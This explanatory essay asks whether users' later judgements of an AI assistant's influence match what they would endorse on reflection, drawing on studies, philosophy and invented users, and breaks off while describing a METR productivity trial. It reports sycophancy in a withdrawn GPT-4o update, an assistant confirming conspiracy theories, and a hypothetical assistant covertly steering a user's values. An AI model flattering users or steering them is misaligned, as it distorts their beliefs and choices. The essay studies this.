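# Whether Users' Later Judgements of an AI Assistant's Influence Match What They Would Endorse on Reflection

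## What is being compared, and why it is hard to measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and give advice in conversation. Someone who uses one for weeks may end up with different beliefs, choices or habits. They can usually say whether they think the change was good, but it is harder to establish how reliable that judgement is.

Ruth, an invented user, runs the front desk of a veterinary practice. For six weeks she has used an assistant to draft letters to clients and to work out what to say to a brother she had been avoiding. She now writes the letters faster, and she has had the conversation with her brother. She has also stopped phoning the friend she used to talk such things over with, because the assistant is always available. When a researcher asks whether the assistant has been good for her, she says yes. The researcher then has to decide what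 would make that answer right.

She may mean that she enjoyed the conversations, or that she gets home earlier. Her answer doesn't show whether she would approve of the whole change, including the lapsed phone calls, if she knew how it had come about and had time to think. She also assumes that the assistant caused the changes she credits to it. An influence here is a change in a user's beliefs, choices or habits that would not have happened without the AI assistant.

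### Four things that can come apart

An in-the-moment rating is approval that a user gives during a conversation or right after it, such as a thumbs-up. A retrospective judgement is the user's verdict, days or weeks later, on whether the AI's influence was good for them, such as Ruth's yes. Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unpressured thought about the influence and how it came about, though philosophers disagree about the exact test. A measured outcome is a result that someone records independently of the user's verdict on the AI, such as minutes per letter or a change on a well-being scale. Researchers can collect ratings, judgements and outcomes directly, but they mostly have to infer reflective endorsement because few people ever think about the influence in this way.

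Ratings can change within two days. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate an AI's answer after the conversation and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant, an estate agent, had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence before one of them pointed out that the policy no longer applied. The sample was tiny, and most of the conversations were about homework. Trust was also the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only barely, so the study is better evidence that people revise their ratings than of how often they do.

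A rating can also differ from a measured outcome. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they were writing. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 82% on a test of truthfulness under conversational pressure, while the version instructed to agree scored 9%. People nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Another AI model graded the finished emails without being told which version had helped, and their quality did not differ significantly.

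Anthropic's guidance on how its model Claude should behave includes an example that shows how ratings can differ from reflective endorsement. The guidance describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Such a learner could give finished code a thumbs-up every evening for six weeks and still disapprove of the habit after thinking it over.

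Retrospective judgement is easier to compare with measured outcome in surgery than in AI. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, patients who had undergone hernia repair or gallbladder removal retrospectively reported more improvement than their symptom scores from before and after the operation showed.

Retrospective judgement and reflective endorsement are the hardest pair to distinguish, since both are judgements by the same person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Claude and found some users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. The transcripts do not show what they thought weeks later, but a person who still held such a belief would presumably look back on the influence with gratitude, and would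 lack the information that informed reflection requires.

People can also endorse an influence that had a bad measured outcome. Sharma and colleagues mention the person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. A skills test would show a loss, but most people would accept the trade. The reverse can also happen, as when Ruth finishes her letters in half the time but comes to dislike that they no longer sound like her.

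Developers care about these differences because they train models partly on user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI has since said it is working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, beyond whether they liked an answer when they got it.

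### Tracking

Retrospective judgements deserve trust to the degree that they separate influences people would endorse on reflection from influences they would not, a property called tracking. Average approval is a poor guide to tracking.

Suppose 100 people have used an assistant as Ruth has. On reflection, 70 would endorse its influence and 30 would not. When asked to look back, 80 of the 100 say it was good for them. Those 80 could include different mixes of people who would and would not endorse the influence.

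| | Say "good" among the 70 who would endorse | Say "good" among the 30 who would not | Say "good" in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements track well | 66 (94%) | 14 (47%) | 80 |
| Judgements do not track | 56 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 80 |

In the upper row, a favourable verdict raises the chance that a user would endorse the influence from 70% to about 83% (66 of the 80 who say "good"). An unfavourable verdict is more informative, since 16 of the 20 users who give one would not endorse the influence. Even here the match is far from perfect, because nearly half of the users who would not endorse the influence still call it good.

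In the lower row, the two kinds of user are equally likely to say "good". Of the 80 who do, 56 would endorse the influence. That is 70%, the same share as among all 100 users, so the researcher learns nothing about any individual by asking. A simple count of matches would hide this. Verdict and endorsement still agree for 62 of the 100 users (56 who approve on both counts and 6 on neither), but only because both are mostly favourable.

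A survey in which 80% of users are satisfied is therefore compatible with either row. It also matters whom a bias affects. If hindsight makes everyone's verdicts somewhat more favourable, as it may have done with the surgery patients, the verdicts can still separate people who would endorse the influence from people who would not. A smaller bias that affects only the second group makes the two harder to tell apart.

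Nobody can directly measure what users would endorse on reflection, because it depends on what they would think in conditions they are seldom in. Researchers use stand-ins, such as a measured outcome or a later expression of regret, but each covers only part of what endorsement means.

### The six weeks that did not happen

Three things make it hard for a verdict like Ruth's to match what she would endorse on reflection. She never sees how things would have gone without the assistant's influence, she reconstructs her starting point from how she sees things now, and the influence may have changed the standard by which she judges it.

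The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the AI or with a different one. Ruth might have spoken to her brother that month anyway. Her friend might already have been drifting away, in which case the assistant filled a gap it hadn't created. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about a user who becomes more isolated. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to it because of the isolation, or both.

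People are also poor judges of what influenced them, even in a single decision. *First Impressions* (2026) compared the sources people ranked as influential with the sources that had actually influenced them. AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Scepticism about the AI did not protect these people from its influence, and it would have made their own account of that influence less accurate.

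The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the assistant. People who are already confident, lonely or short of time then end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the assistant or chance. Researchers use statistical tests to estimate the role of chance. The control group goes without the assistant or gets whatever the researchers want to compare the assistant with.

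The control group determines what the trial can show. Naveed and Fain compared versions of one model, so their results bear on what a different assistant would have done, but not on what people would have written without one. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared three groups, which received a chatbot, a written questionnaire or no support. An exploratory analysis suggested that part of the benefit over no support came from structured thinking, which the questionnaire prompted about as well as the chatbot did, and that the chatbot mainly added a sense of accountability. Someone in Ruth's position could easily credit an AI with a benefit that came from sitting down to think.

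Researchers state the size of a difference either in points on the scale they used, which are easy to picture, or in standard deviations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), after the first conversation, people rated an AI that sought a relationship with them 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than one that avoided a relationship. Whether 11 points is a lot depends on how widely people's ratings vary. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a figure, usually written *d*, that readers can compare across scales.

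An online memory course for older adults provides an example of converting scale points to standard deviations. *A Mixed‐Methods Investigation of the Role of Sense of Community* reports that participants' average confidence in their memory rose from 6.28 to 7.28 on a ten-point scale, a rise it gives as 0.75 standard deviations. That figure corresponds to dividing the rise by the spread of people's individual changes; dividing by the spread of their starting scores would give 0.59. The comparison is between the same people before and after the course, with no control group, so other things that happened in between could have contributed to the rise.

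In the goal-setting trial, chatbot users were more satisfied than the control group by 0.86 standard deviations at the first measurement and 0.32 at the follow-up. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was more satisfied than about 80% of the control group at first and about 63% at the follow-up. Using only the early ratings would have considerably overstated the later difference between the groups.

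A trial measures an average across a group, so it can show that assistants speed up people like Ruth, but not that Ruth herself gained. A measured gain also doesn't show whether anyone would endorse it.

### Looking back with a changed memory and a changed standard

To judge whether six weeks did her good, Ruth has to compare how she feels now with how she remembers feeling then. Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries to compare people's recollections of their past life satisfaction with what they had reported at the time. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated the decline. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* describes the German data, in which 11,056 people rated their satisfaction yearly for a decade and then picked which of nine line graphs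 best matched how it had changed. Their choices broadly fitted their earlier answers but were skewed towards how they felt when choosing. In the British data, about half of respondents correctly recalled how their satisfaction compared with the year before, so memory is biased but still informative. If Ruth is happy this month because of a pay rise, the past six weeks will look like progress, and she may give the assistant some of the credit.

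*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes one way this could work, which psychologists call the implicit theory of change. People assess their present state, then use a belief about whether such things tend to change to infer what their past state was. If they expect a course to have improved a skill when it has not, they remember having been worse at it than they were. In the same way, a belief that AI makes people better writers could lead Ruth to remember her earlier writing as worse than it was.

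Such distortion may occur within a week. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Harris voters asked a week after the election recalled being more hopeful than their earlier answers showed, and Trump voters recalled being gloomier. Working with an AI adds another difficulty because the user must also remember who did what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people were worst at recalling the source of their creative work when they had mixed their contributions with an AI's, and they were more confident than their accuracy warranted.

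Even if Ruth remembers everything correctly, she may be judging by a different standard than before. Vanier and colleagues trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard thought they had acquired a stricter idea of what dogmatism is. If so, their later standard was the better one, and a changed standard is not always an error. A person's priorities can also change, as when someone with a lasting injury comes to value friendships more and physical ability less.

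The evidence that standards and priorities shift in this way is more suggestive than conclusive. *Response shifting*, a review of qualitative health research, covers 14 studies. The researchers in all 14 inferred that a shift had occurred, but they were looking for one.

An AI assistant may itself change the preferences that a user later judges it by. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the experiments do not establish a lasting preference change, meaning a change in what a person wants rather than in what they believe will get it. If the change does last, Ruth will judge the loss of her phone calls with preferences that the assistant helped to form. Some definitions of endorsement use these later preferences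 as the standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, assesses endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end.

A retrospective judgement alone does not show which obstacle has affected it. In *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, people remembered their health five years earlier as better than people five years younger rated their current health. The researchers had three possible explanations. People may become more tolerant of health problems with age, they may remember the good and forget the bad, or they may share the common belief that health declines and infer from it that their own used to be better.

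A record from before the six weeks would help with memory, but the standard for judging would still be in doubt. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient, Bill, who rated his pain at 8 out of 10 before treatment and 5 after it. Looking at both scores, he tells his clinician that the 8 should have been a 6. His improvement is three points according to the original scores, but only one point using his revised score.

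## Tests of reflective endorsement, applied to one user whose values changed

Philosophers disagree about what informed and unpressured thought requires, and about who should do the thinking once the person has changed. The disagreement matters a great deal when an assistant may have changed what a user values, as an invented case shows, but little when it has only saved her time on letters.

Frances is 43 and manages a region for a building-supplies company. She had worked towards a seat on its board for ten years, and in January she would have said without hesitation that it mattered more to her than evenings at home. That month she began talking about her life with an AI assistant for about half an hour most nights. By April she ranked time with her husband and two sons above the seat. She has withdrawn as a candidate and is glad she did.

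The conversations could have gone in two ways. In the open version, the assistant asks Frances to describe both lives in detail, makes the case for the board when she seems to be changing her mind too quickly, and admits when it is guessing. In the steered version, it answers warmly and at length when she mentions home and flatly when she mentions work, and it never asks what she would miss. This bias is an accident of training, and Frances doesn't notice it. In both versions, the assistant also wrongly tells her that the company's directors spend about ten nights a month away from home, when the true figure is four. Frances feels the same when she looks back in April, whichever version took place.

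Frances's ranking might have changed even though her basic wants did not. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a person who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety, but has wanted physical pleasure all along. Frances may likewise have always wanted to be needed, and have learned that her sons need her more than the board does. She would then have changed only her belief about how to get what she wants, and an observer could check whether the new belief is correct. Pettigrew doubts that this explains every case, because it is hard to name one thing that a contented childless person wanted and still wants after becoming a devoted parent. The tests are harder to apply when basic wants do change, so this section assumes that Frances's did.

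### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the simplest test. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as leave work at five. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has a second-order volition, and someone who doesn't care which desires move him is a "wanton". Frankfurt granted that some other species make choices and may even deliberate (quoted in Pomona College course notes), but he thought that only humans form desires about their desires.

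He illustrated the idea with drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing some other desire would win, whereas the willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Frances is like the willing addict, because she wants evenings at home and, when a late meeting comes up, she wants that desire to win. She passes in both versions, because the test depends only on how her desires fit together in April.

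An influence that can change a first-order desire can presumably change a second-order one too. In January Frances wanted to be someone who put the board first, and in April she wants to be someone who doesn't. Pettigrew observes that the two levels often shift together, so anyone who appeals to second-order desires must still choose between the old ones and the new ones. In 1986 Marilyn Friedman asked why second-order desires should have authority at all. A person whose desires conflict could bring them into line by revising either level.

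In later work, Frankfurt held that if a person fully identifies with what moves her, the causes of that identification are irrelevant to her responsibility. That may be right about responsibility, since Frances should answer for withdrawing her name whatever led her to want to. But full identification is too weak a test of whether an AI's influence was good for her, because she could pass it whether the AI talked with her openly or steered her.

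### What she thinks after reading the logs

John Christman made the history of a desire part of the test. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted it if she had been paying attention. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how it came about. She is alienated if she feels the desire as a constraint, wants to repudiate it and cannot fit it into an account of her life that she accepts; a lack of enthusiasm is not enough. Christman also required that her acceptance hold up across a variety of circumstances and that nothing be distorting her capacity to reflect.

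Suppose that Frances gets the full logs and has time to read them. In the open version, she finds that the assistant argued both sides, and she has little to object to. In the steered version, she may notice that for three months the assistant responded flatly whenever she mentioned her work. If she feels tampered with, and spending evenings with her sons begins to seem like someone else's choice, the influence fails Christman's later test. She could instead accept that the assistant steered her dishonestly but still think she ended up with the right values, in which case the same influence passes. The history affects the result only through her reaction to it, and two people could react differently to identical logs.

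The 1991 wording is stricter about the steered version. In early February, Frances still wanted the board seat and would have objected strongly to an assistant that used warm replies to talk her out of it. By April, she had lost most of her motive to object. The verdict can therefore depend on when she learns about the process.

Logs would also give Frances only part of the history, because they record the words but not why the model produced them, and people often misjudge which sources have influenced them. Christman's second safeguard is also harder to satisfy if she now thinks everything through with the assistant. She would need to reflect on how her values changed without its help, on several occasions, and preferably with someone who knew her in January.

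### What a better-informed Frances would want

Frances believes that directors are away ten nights a month, but the true figure is four. An informed-preference test would start by correcting that belief. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that a desire is rational if it survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. If Frances pictures four nights instead of ten and wants the seat again, her April ranking rested on a mistake. If her ranking doesn't change, it passes the test, at least for this fact.

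Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, an all-knowing Frances would have no use for an AI assistant herself, but she might well want the ordinary Frances to have one.

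These accounts handle the mistake about travel well. They have more trouble with the change in values, because two people can agree on every fact and still rank ambition and family differently. A fully informed adviser with Frances's January values might tell her to take the seat, while one with her April values might tell her to go home. Someone has to choose the adviser's values before consulting the adviser, but the test was supposed to settle that choice.

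David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised the different objection that no adviser could have all the information. To compare the two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like. Someone who had spent twenty years as a director would not experience family life as Frances does, and the order in which the adviser lived the two lives would affect the comparison. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and then remembers them all at once. He doubted that anyone could make sense of so many first-hand perspectives together, or that the resulting person would have any special authority over the original one.

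### Better off, as judged by herself

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, explains where that standard is easy to apply and where it isn't. It is easy to apply to Luke and Ted, who both wanted the result before they were nudged. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medication but forgets, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until the graphic pictures on cigarette packets put him off. The standard is harder to apply to Mary, because she would prefer a cheap health plan with limited cover if that were the default, but an expensive plan with wider cover if that were the default instead.

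If Frances had complained in January that she kept staying late against her own better judgement, she would be like Ted and would pass easily. Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how common such cases are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, had suspected that cases like Ted's were much rarer. He objected that the survey counted even very minor issues, and that it opened by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

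Frances had made no such complaint. She is closer to another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings stopped him. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The assistant left Frances better off by the preferences she held in April, but by those she held in January, it took away something she had wanted for ten years. Sunstein thinks we may have to settle such cases by investigating people's welfare directly, or by looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively. He still gives the later judgement a role, because an influence that people dislike afterwards fails the standard.

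Sugden doubts that there is a stable later judgement to consult. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasises what he would lose without it. Thomas would have refused if the doctor had emphasised the risks. Sunstein supposes that he will be content either way. Sugden replies that Thomas might look at a medical website shortly before the operation, see the opposite emphasis and wish he had refused. A judgement that varies with the context cannot be used to choose between contexts. Frances, similarly, may be glad over Sunday lunch with her sons and much less glad on the day a colleague she trained joins the board.

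Sugden also rejects the alternative of looking for what Frances would prefer if nothing were biasing her, because he sees no psychological basis for supposing that people have settled preferences underneath their biases. If he is right, this is a problem for Brandt and Railton too, at least where correcting errors would leave more than one possible answer. A researcher can still ask Frances on several occasions and in several moods, and a verdict that stays the same is better evidence than one that changes. This will not entirely satisfy Sugden, since the researcher has chosen the occasions.

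The wording of the question matters too. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that people can be glad of a choice and still object to having been steered into it, because they want to shape their own lives, mistakes included. Frances might be glad that she withdrew her name but resent the assistant's part in it. Researchers who surveyed her only about the withdrawal would record her as satisfied.

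Pettigrew also takes Thaler and Sunstein to mean an idealised judgement, the one a person would make with all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational thinking. Somebody then has to decide what is irrational. His example is a person who could pay £200 a month into a pension but prefers to stay at £140 because he cares much less about his retired self than his present one. Some theorists call that an error, and others call it a permissible preference. Frances will have a smaller pension without the director's salary, so her verdict may depend on the same dispute. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, unless misleading evidence produced that view.

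### Which Frances should judge

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust the later Frances. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit the available options through a process the person is unaware of. He distinguished this from character planning, in which someone sees that a thing is out of reach and deliberately tries to want it less, and from learning. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas preferences learned from experience tend to stay.

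Suppose Frances had heard in February that the chairman favoured somebody else. Her new ranking would then look suspiciously convenient. If the chairman offered her the seat after all in May and her old longing came straight back, that would fit Elster's explanation that she had stopped wanting the seat because she thought she couldn't have it. If the seat was open to her throughout, his test gives no ground for suspicion in either version, because nothing had narrowed her options. The test detects resignation but would miss the kind of persuasion the steered assistant practised.

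L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives reasons to distrust the earlier Frances as well. On Paul's definitions, as set out in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or her sense of being herself. Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. In January Frances had seldom been home before her sons' bedtime, so she could not have known what a whole spring of evenings at home would be like. In April she knows, but she judges those evenings with preferences that came with the change.

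Paul suggests that someone facing such an experience should ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. This advice suits someone deciding whether to have a child, but Frances never faced a comparable decision. She opened an app to talk about her week, and nobody told her that she might stop wanting to join the board.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that people's own judgement gives no unique answer about such experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. If Frances had never opened the app, she might now be on the board and equally glad. If so, a researcher can learn very little from her actual gladness in April about which path was better for her. Paul and Sunstein think that measures of welfare might settle the question, although they see serious questions about whether the goods in two such different lives can be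 measured on one scale.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) makes a case for the later self as judge. Callard describes people who work to acquire a value they do not yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class in order to come to love classical music. Callard calls the student's first reasons proleptic, meaning that the student acts for the sake of a value she knows she grasps only dimly and expects to understand properly later. Her later self is a suitable judge because she was already trying to reach that point of view.

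Callard's argument applies to Frances only if she was aspiring to change, not if she came for help with a presentation and her values drifted. If her first message in January said that she envied colleagues who minded missing supper and wished she minded too, her approval in April completes a change she had begun. But the assistant might also have steered her into the aspiration in the second week, so it matters who first raised the subject.

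In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves who exist at different times and have different values. The self who makes a decision makes it on behalf of them all, rather than by its own values alone. Only the selves who would exist in a possible life score it, and each scores the life as a whole. Pettigrew calls these scores local utilities. The deciding self gives the selves weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of their scores is the life's global utility.

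A simpler rule would be to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew shows why this is not enough. One person scores life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If she adopts a child, those scores will fall to 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so an influence towards it would pass, yet it would leave her with a life she values far less. Suppose that before deciding she gives her current self three quarters of the weight and her later self one quarter. The global utility of parenthood is then 99 (¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12), while that of childlessness stays at 120, which rightly counts against the influence.

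The same arithmetic applies to Frances, here with invented figures. Three selves score the life in which the conversations changed her values and the life in which she never had the conversations and joined the board.

| | Life in which her values change | Life in which they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Frances up to January | 30 | 60 |
| Frances in April | 90 | 60 |
| Frances at 65 | 70 | 60 |

The unchanged life comes to 60 whatever the weights, because her values in it never alter. The changed life depends on them:

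| Weights (January, April, age 65) | Changed life | Unchanged life | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 55 | 60 | Unchanged |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 63.3 | 60 | Changed |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 70 | 60 | Changed |

The verdict switches when the January self's share of the weight reaches 40%, if the two later selves split the rest equally. Pettigrew's own test for a nudge requires global utility to be higher with the nudge than without it, both before and after the nudge. People often give most weight to the self they are at the time. If Frances does so, the influence fails in January (55 against 60) and passes in April (70 against 60), so it fails overall. It would pass if she weighted her selves equally at both dates.

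Pettigrew thinks there are limits on the weights she may choose. She must give at least some weight to every self whose values she does not find morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from, such as the ten years of late nights that paid for the house where she now spends her evenings. A future self who will bear most of the consequences may have a claim too. Many weights are permissible within those limits, and most people have never settled on any. For them, Pettigrew would ask what weights they would have set if they had thought about it, though he admits that this is hard to find out. Researchers who write formal objectives for AI systems whose users change have to make a similar choice.

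The method also has a weakness in judging influence, because a large enough change in a user's values can produce approval even when the weights favour her earlier self. If the steered assistant had made Frances more fervent, so that in April she scored her new life at 120 instead of 90, the weights that favour her January self would give 62.5, which counts as approval.

### Approval that the influence itself produced

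A successful manipulation could leave Frances as glad as an honest conversation would. Sunstein acknowledges this worry by recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother. In Pettigrew's gentler case, a man is firmly opposed to adopting a child until his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him agree. Within months he loves the child, and when he learns exactly what the government did, he says he is happy it did so. He passes Frankfurt's test and the "as judged by themselves" standard. He probably passes Christman's 2009 test too, since he knows the whole process and feels no alienation.

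Gerald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s, required endorsement to be procedurally independent, meaning that manipulation or deception must not have produced the endorsement along with the desire. For Frances, the question is whether the assistant changed how she reflects as well as what she wants. A few weeks without the assistant and a long talk with a friend who remembers her in January would help to show this. Dworkin's test would detect an influence that fades with time away from the assistant. It would not help with the adoptive father, who could reflect alone for a year and still be glad, because by then he has a child he loves.

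His gladness is reasonable, but it may not show that his values changed in a good way. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that will very probably give her child an aggressive cancer at around forty if she conceives now. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child, would not exchange it for any other, and will be glad she did not wait. That gladness is still a bad reason for not waiting. Attachment gives people a reason to keep what they have, but it is much weaker evidence that they came to have it in a good way. Frances could say without contradiction that she will never again put the board before her sons and that the assistant should not have pressured her.

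This seems the best reply for anyone who still wants to use people's own judgements, because it keeps part of what they say. It also explains why researchers should ask about the influence and the resulting life separately. But the reply is incomplete, because the adoptive father approves of the influence too. He cannot easily wish it had never happened when it led to something he would not give up.

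Alfred Mele's test in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) does not rely on the person's approval. Ann is a philosopher who has made herself hard-working over many years. Her colleague Beth is easygoing until brainwashers hired by her dean give her values just like Ann's overnight. Beth now endorses her values as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele denies that they are Beth's own in the same way, because the process bypassed her capacity to weigh and revise what she values. The open conversations engaged that capacity in Frances, and the steered ones partly bypassed it.

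Mele's approach gives the right answer about brainwashing, but it means that Frances could not settle whether the influence was legitimate, however carefully she reflected. Somebody would have to study the logs and the model. Bypassing is also a matter of degree. Parents, colleagues and novels change people in ways those people never consider, and Pettigrew notes that most liberal philosophers accept that nobody is the sole author of her own ends.

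Pettigrew thinks the influencer's power makes the influence wrong. He considers a government that nudges a person into parenthood when she has not settled how to weigh her selves, and would have chosen to stay childless if she had settled this. If autonomy requires only that she endorse her ends and how she came by them, the nudge does not violate it, because she endorses both afterwards. He still objects, because an actor with very significant power over people's lives should not be shaping what they want. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every night plausibly has such power. On this view, a friend who showed the same bias over three months of dinners would be doing something less serious, even if Frances's values changed in the same way.

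Giving the January Frances a veto would also block manipulation, but it would block beneficial changes too. A cult member would veto the conversations that helped her leave, and a prejudiced person would veto losing the prejudice. Pettigrew's weights are one attempt to give the earlier self some influence without letting it control the outcome.

Researchers could test how informative this kind of approval is by randomly assigning people like Frances to an assistant that favours home life or one that favours work. If 90% of each group were glad of where they ended up, researchers could not use that approval to judge which assistant was better for them. If those who moved towards work regretted it noticeably more often, participants' judgements would depend on something besides having been influenced. Researchers still would not know whether home life was better or the assistant that favoured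 it was more persuasive.

### The test in Claude's constitution

In Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic limits acceptable reliance to the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". The word "would" makes the standard hypothetical, as in informed-preference accounts and Pettigrew's reading of Thaler and Sunstein, so nobody has to ask the person. The sentence does not specify how much the person must know, how long she should reflect or, if she has changed, which self should do the reflecting.

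In the surrounding text's coding example, the standard is the person's existing goals, as it was for Luke and his medication. The text also covers cases in which Claude "can reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in someone's interest, whatever she has said about it. This is closer to Railton's adviser, except that Claude lacks full information. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

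Taken alone, the sentence on reliance most resembles an informed-preference test, with examples that favour the goals a person already has. It is not Christman's test, because it contains nothing about how the reliance developed. Other parts of the document do cover how a person was influenced. Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", which is close to Mele's account of what happened to Beth. They also treat it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This resembles Christman's question of whether a person would have resisted a process if she had attended to it.

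The warning sign would work less well for unintended influence, because it applies when Claude is attempting to influence someone. The steered assistant wasn't attempting to influence Frances, but it had a lean that nobody had noticed. Other parts of the document would still count against those conversations, because Claude is supposed to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. The warning sign also doesn't specify when the user's reaction should be judged. Frances would have been upset to learn about the lean in February, but by April she might not mind.

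To apply the standard during a conversation, the model has to predict whether the person would approve of its influence on them. Pettigrew describes nudging in the same way, with the nudger asking what the other person would say under ideal conditions. The prediction is harder for Claude when the person's values are changing, because its own replies may be helping to produce the answer it predicts.

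The constitution's standard fits Frances's nightly half-hour better than it fits her change in values. The half-hour is reliance, and she could say whether she approves of the habit. Her new ranking of family over ambition is a preference change, which the sentence on reliance does not mention. The document also expresses a broader hope that AI will help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse" and to see more truly "by their own lights". Those phrases extend endorsement to the reflection itself, as Dworkin did, but they do not establish whether Frances's January values or her April values should count. The coding example comes closest to an answer, because a wish the learner has already stated counts against her present contentment with finished code. An assistant that treated Frances the same way would have brought up the board seat in February, before she stopped wanting it.

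## Developers' estimates of time saved, and methods for asking people to look back

Speed at work is an easier case than Frances's change of values, because we can tell whether a job took two hours or three without choosing between her January and April selves. An estimate of time saved is narrower than a retrospective judgement, since it doesn't cover whether the saving was worth having. But people who call an AI assistant good for their work often have such an estimate in mind, and researchers can check it by timing the work.

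### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known check on developers' estimates of time saved comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). They had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they would have done anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

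Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes that a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks in total, which took two hours each on average.

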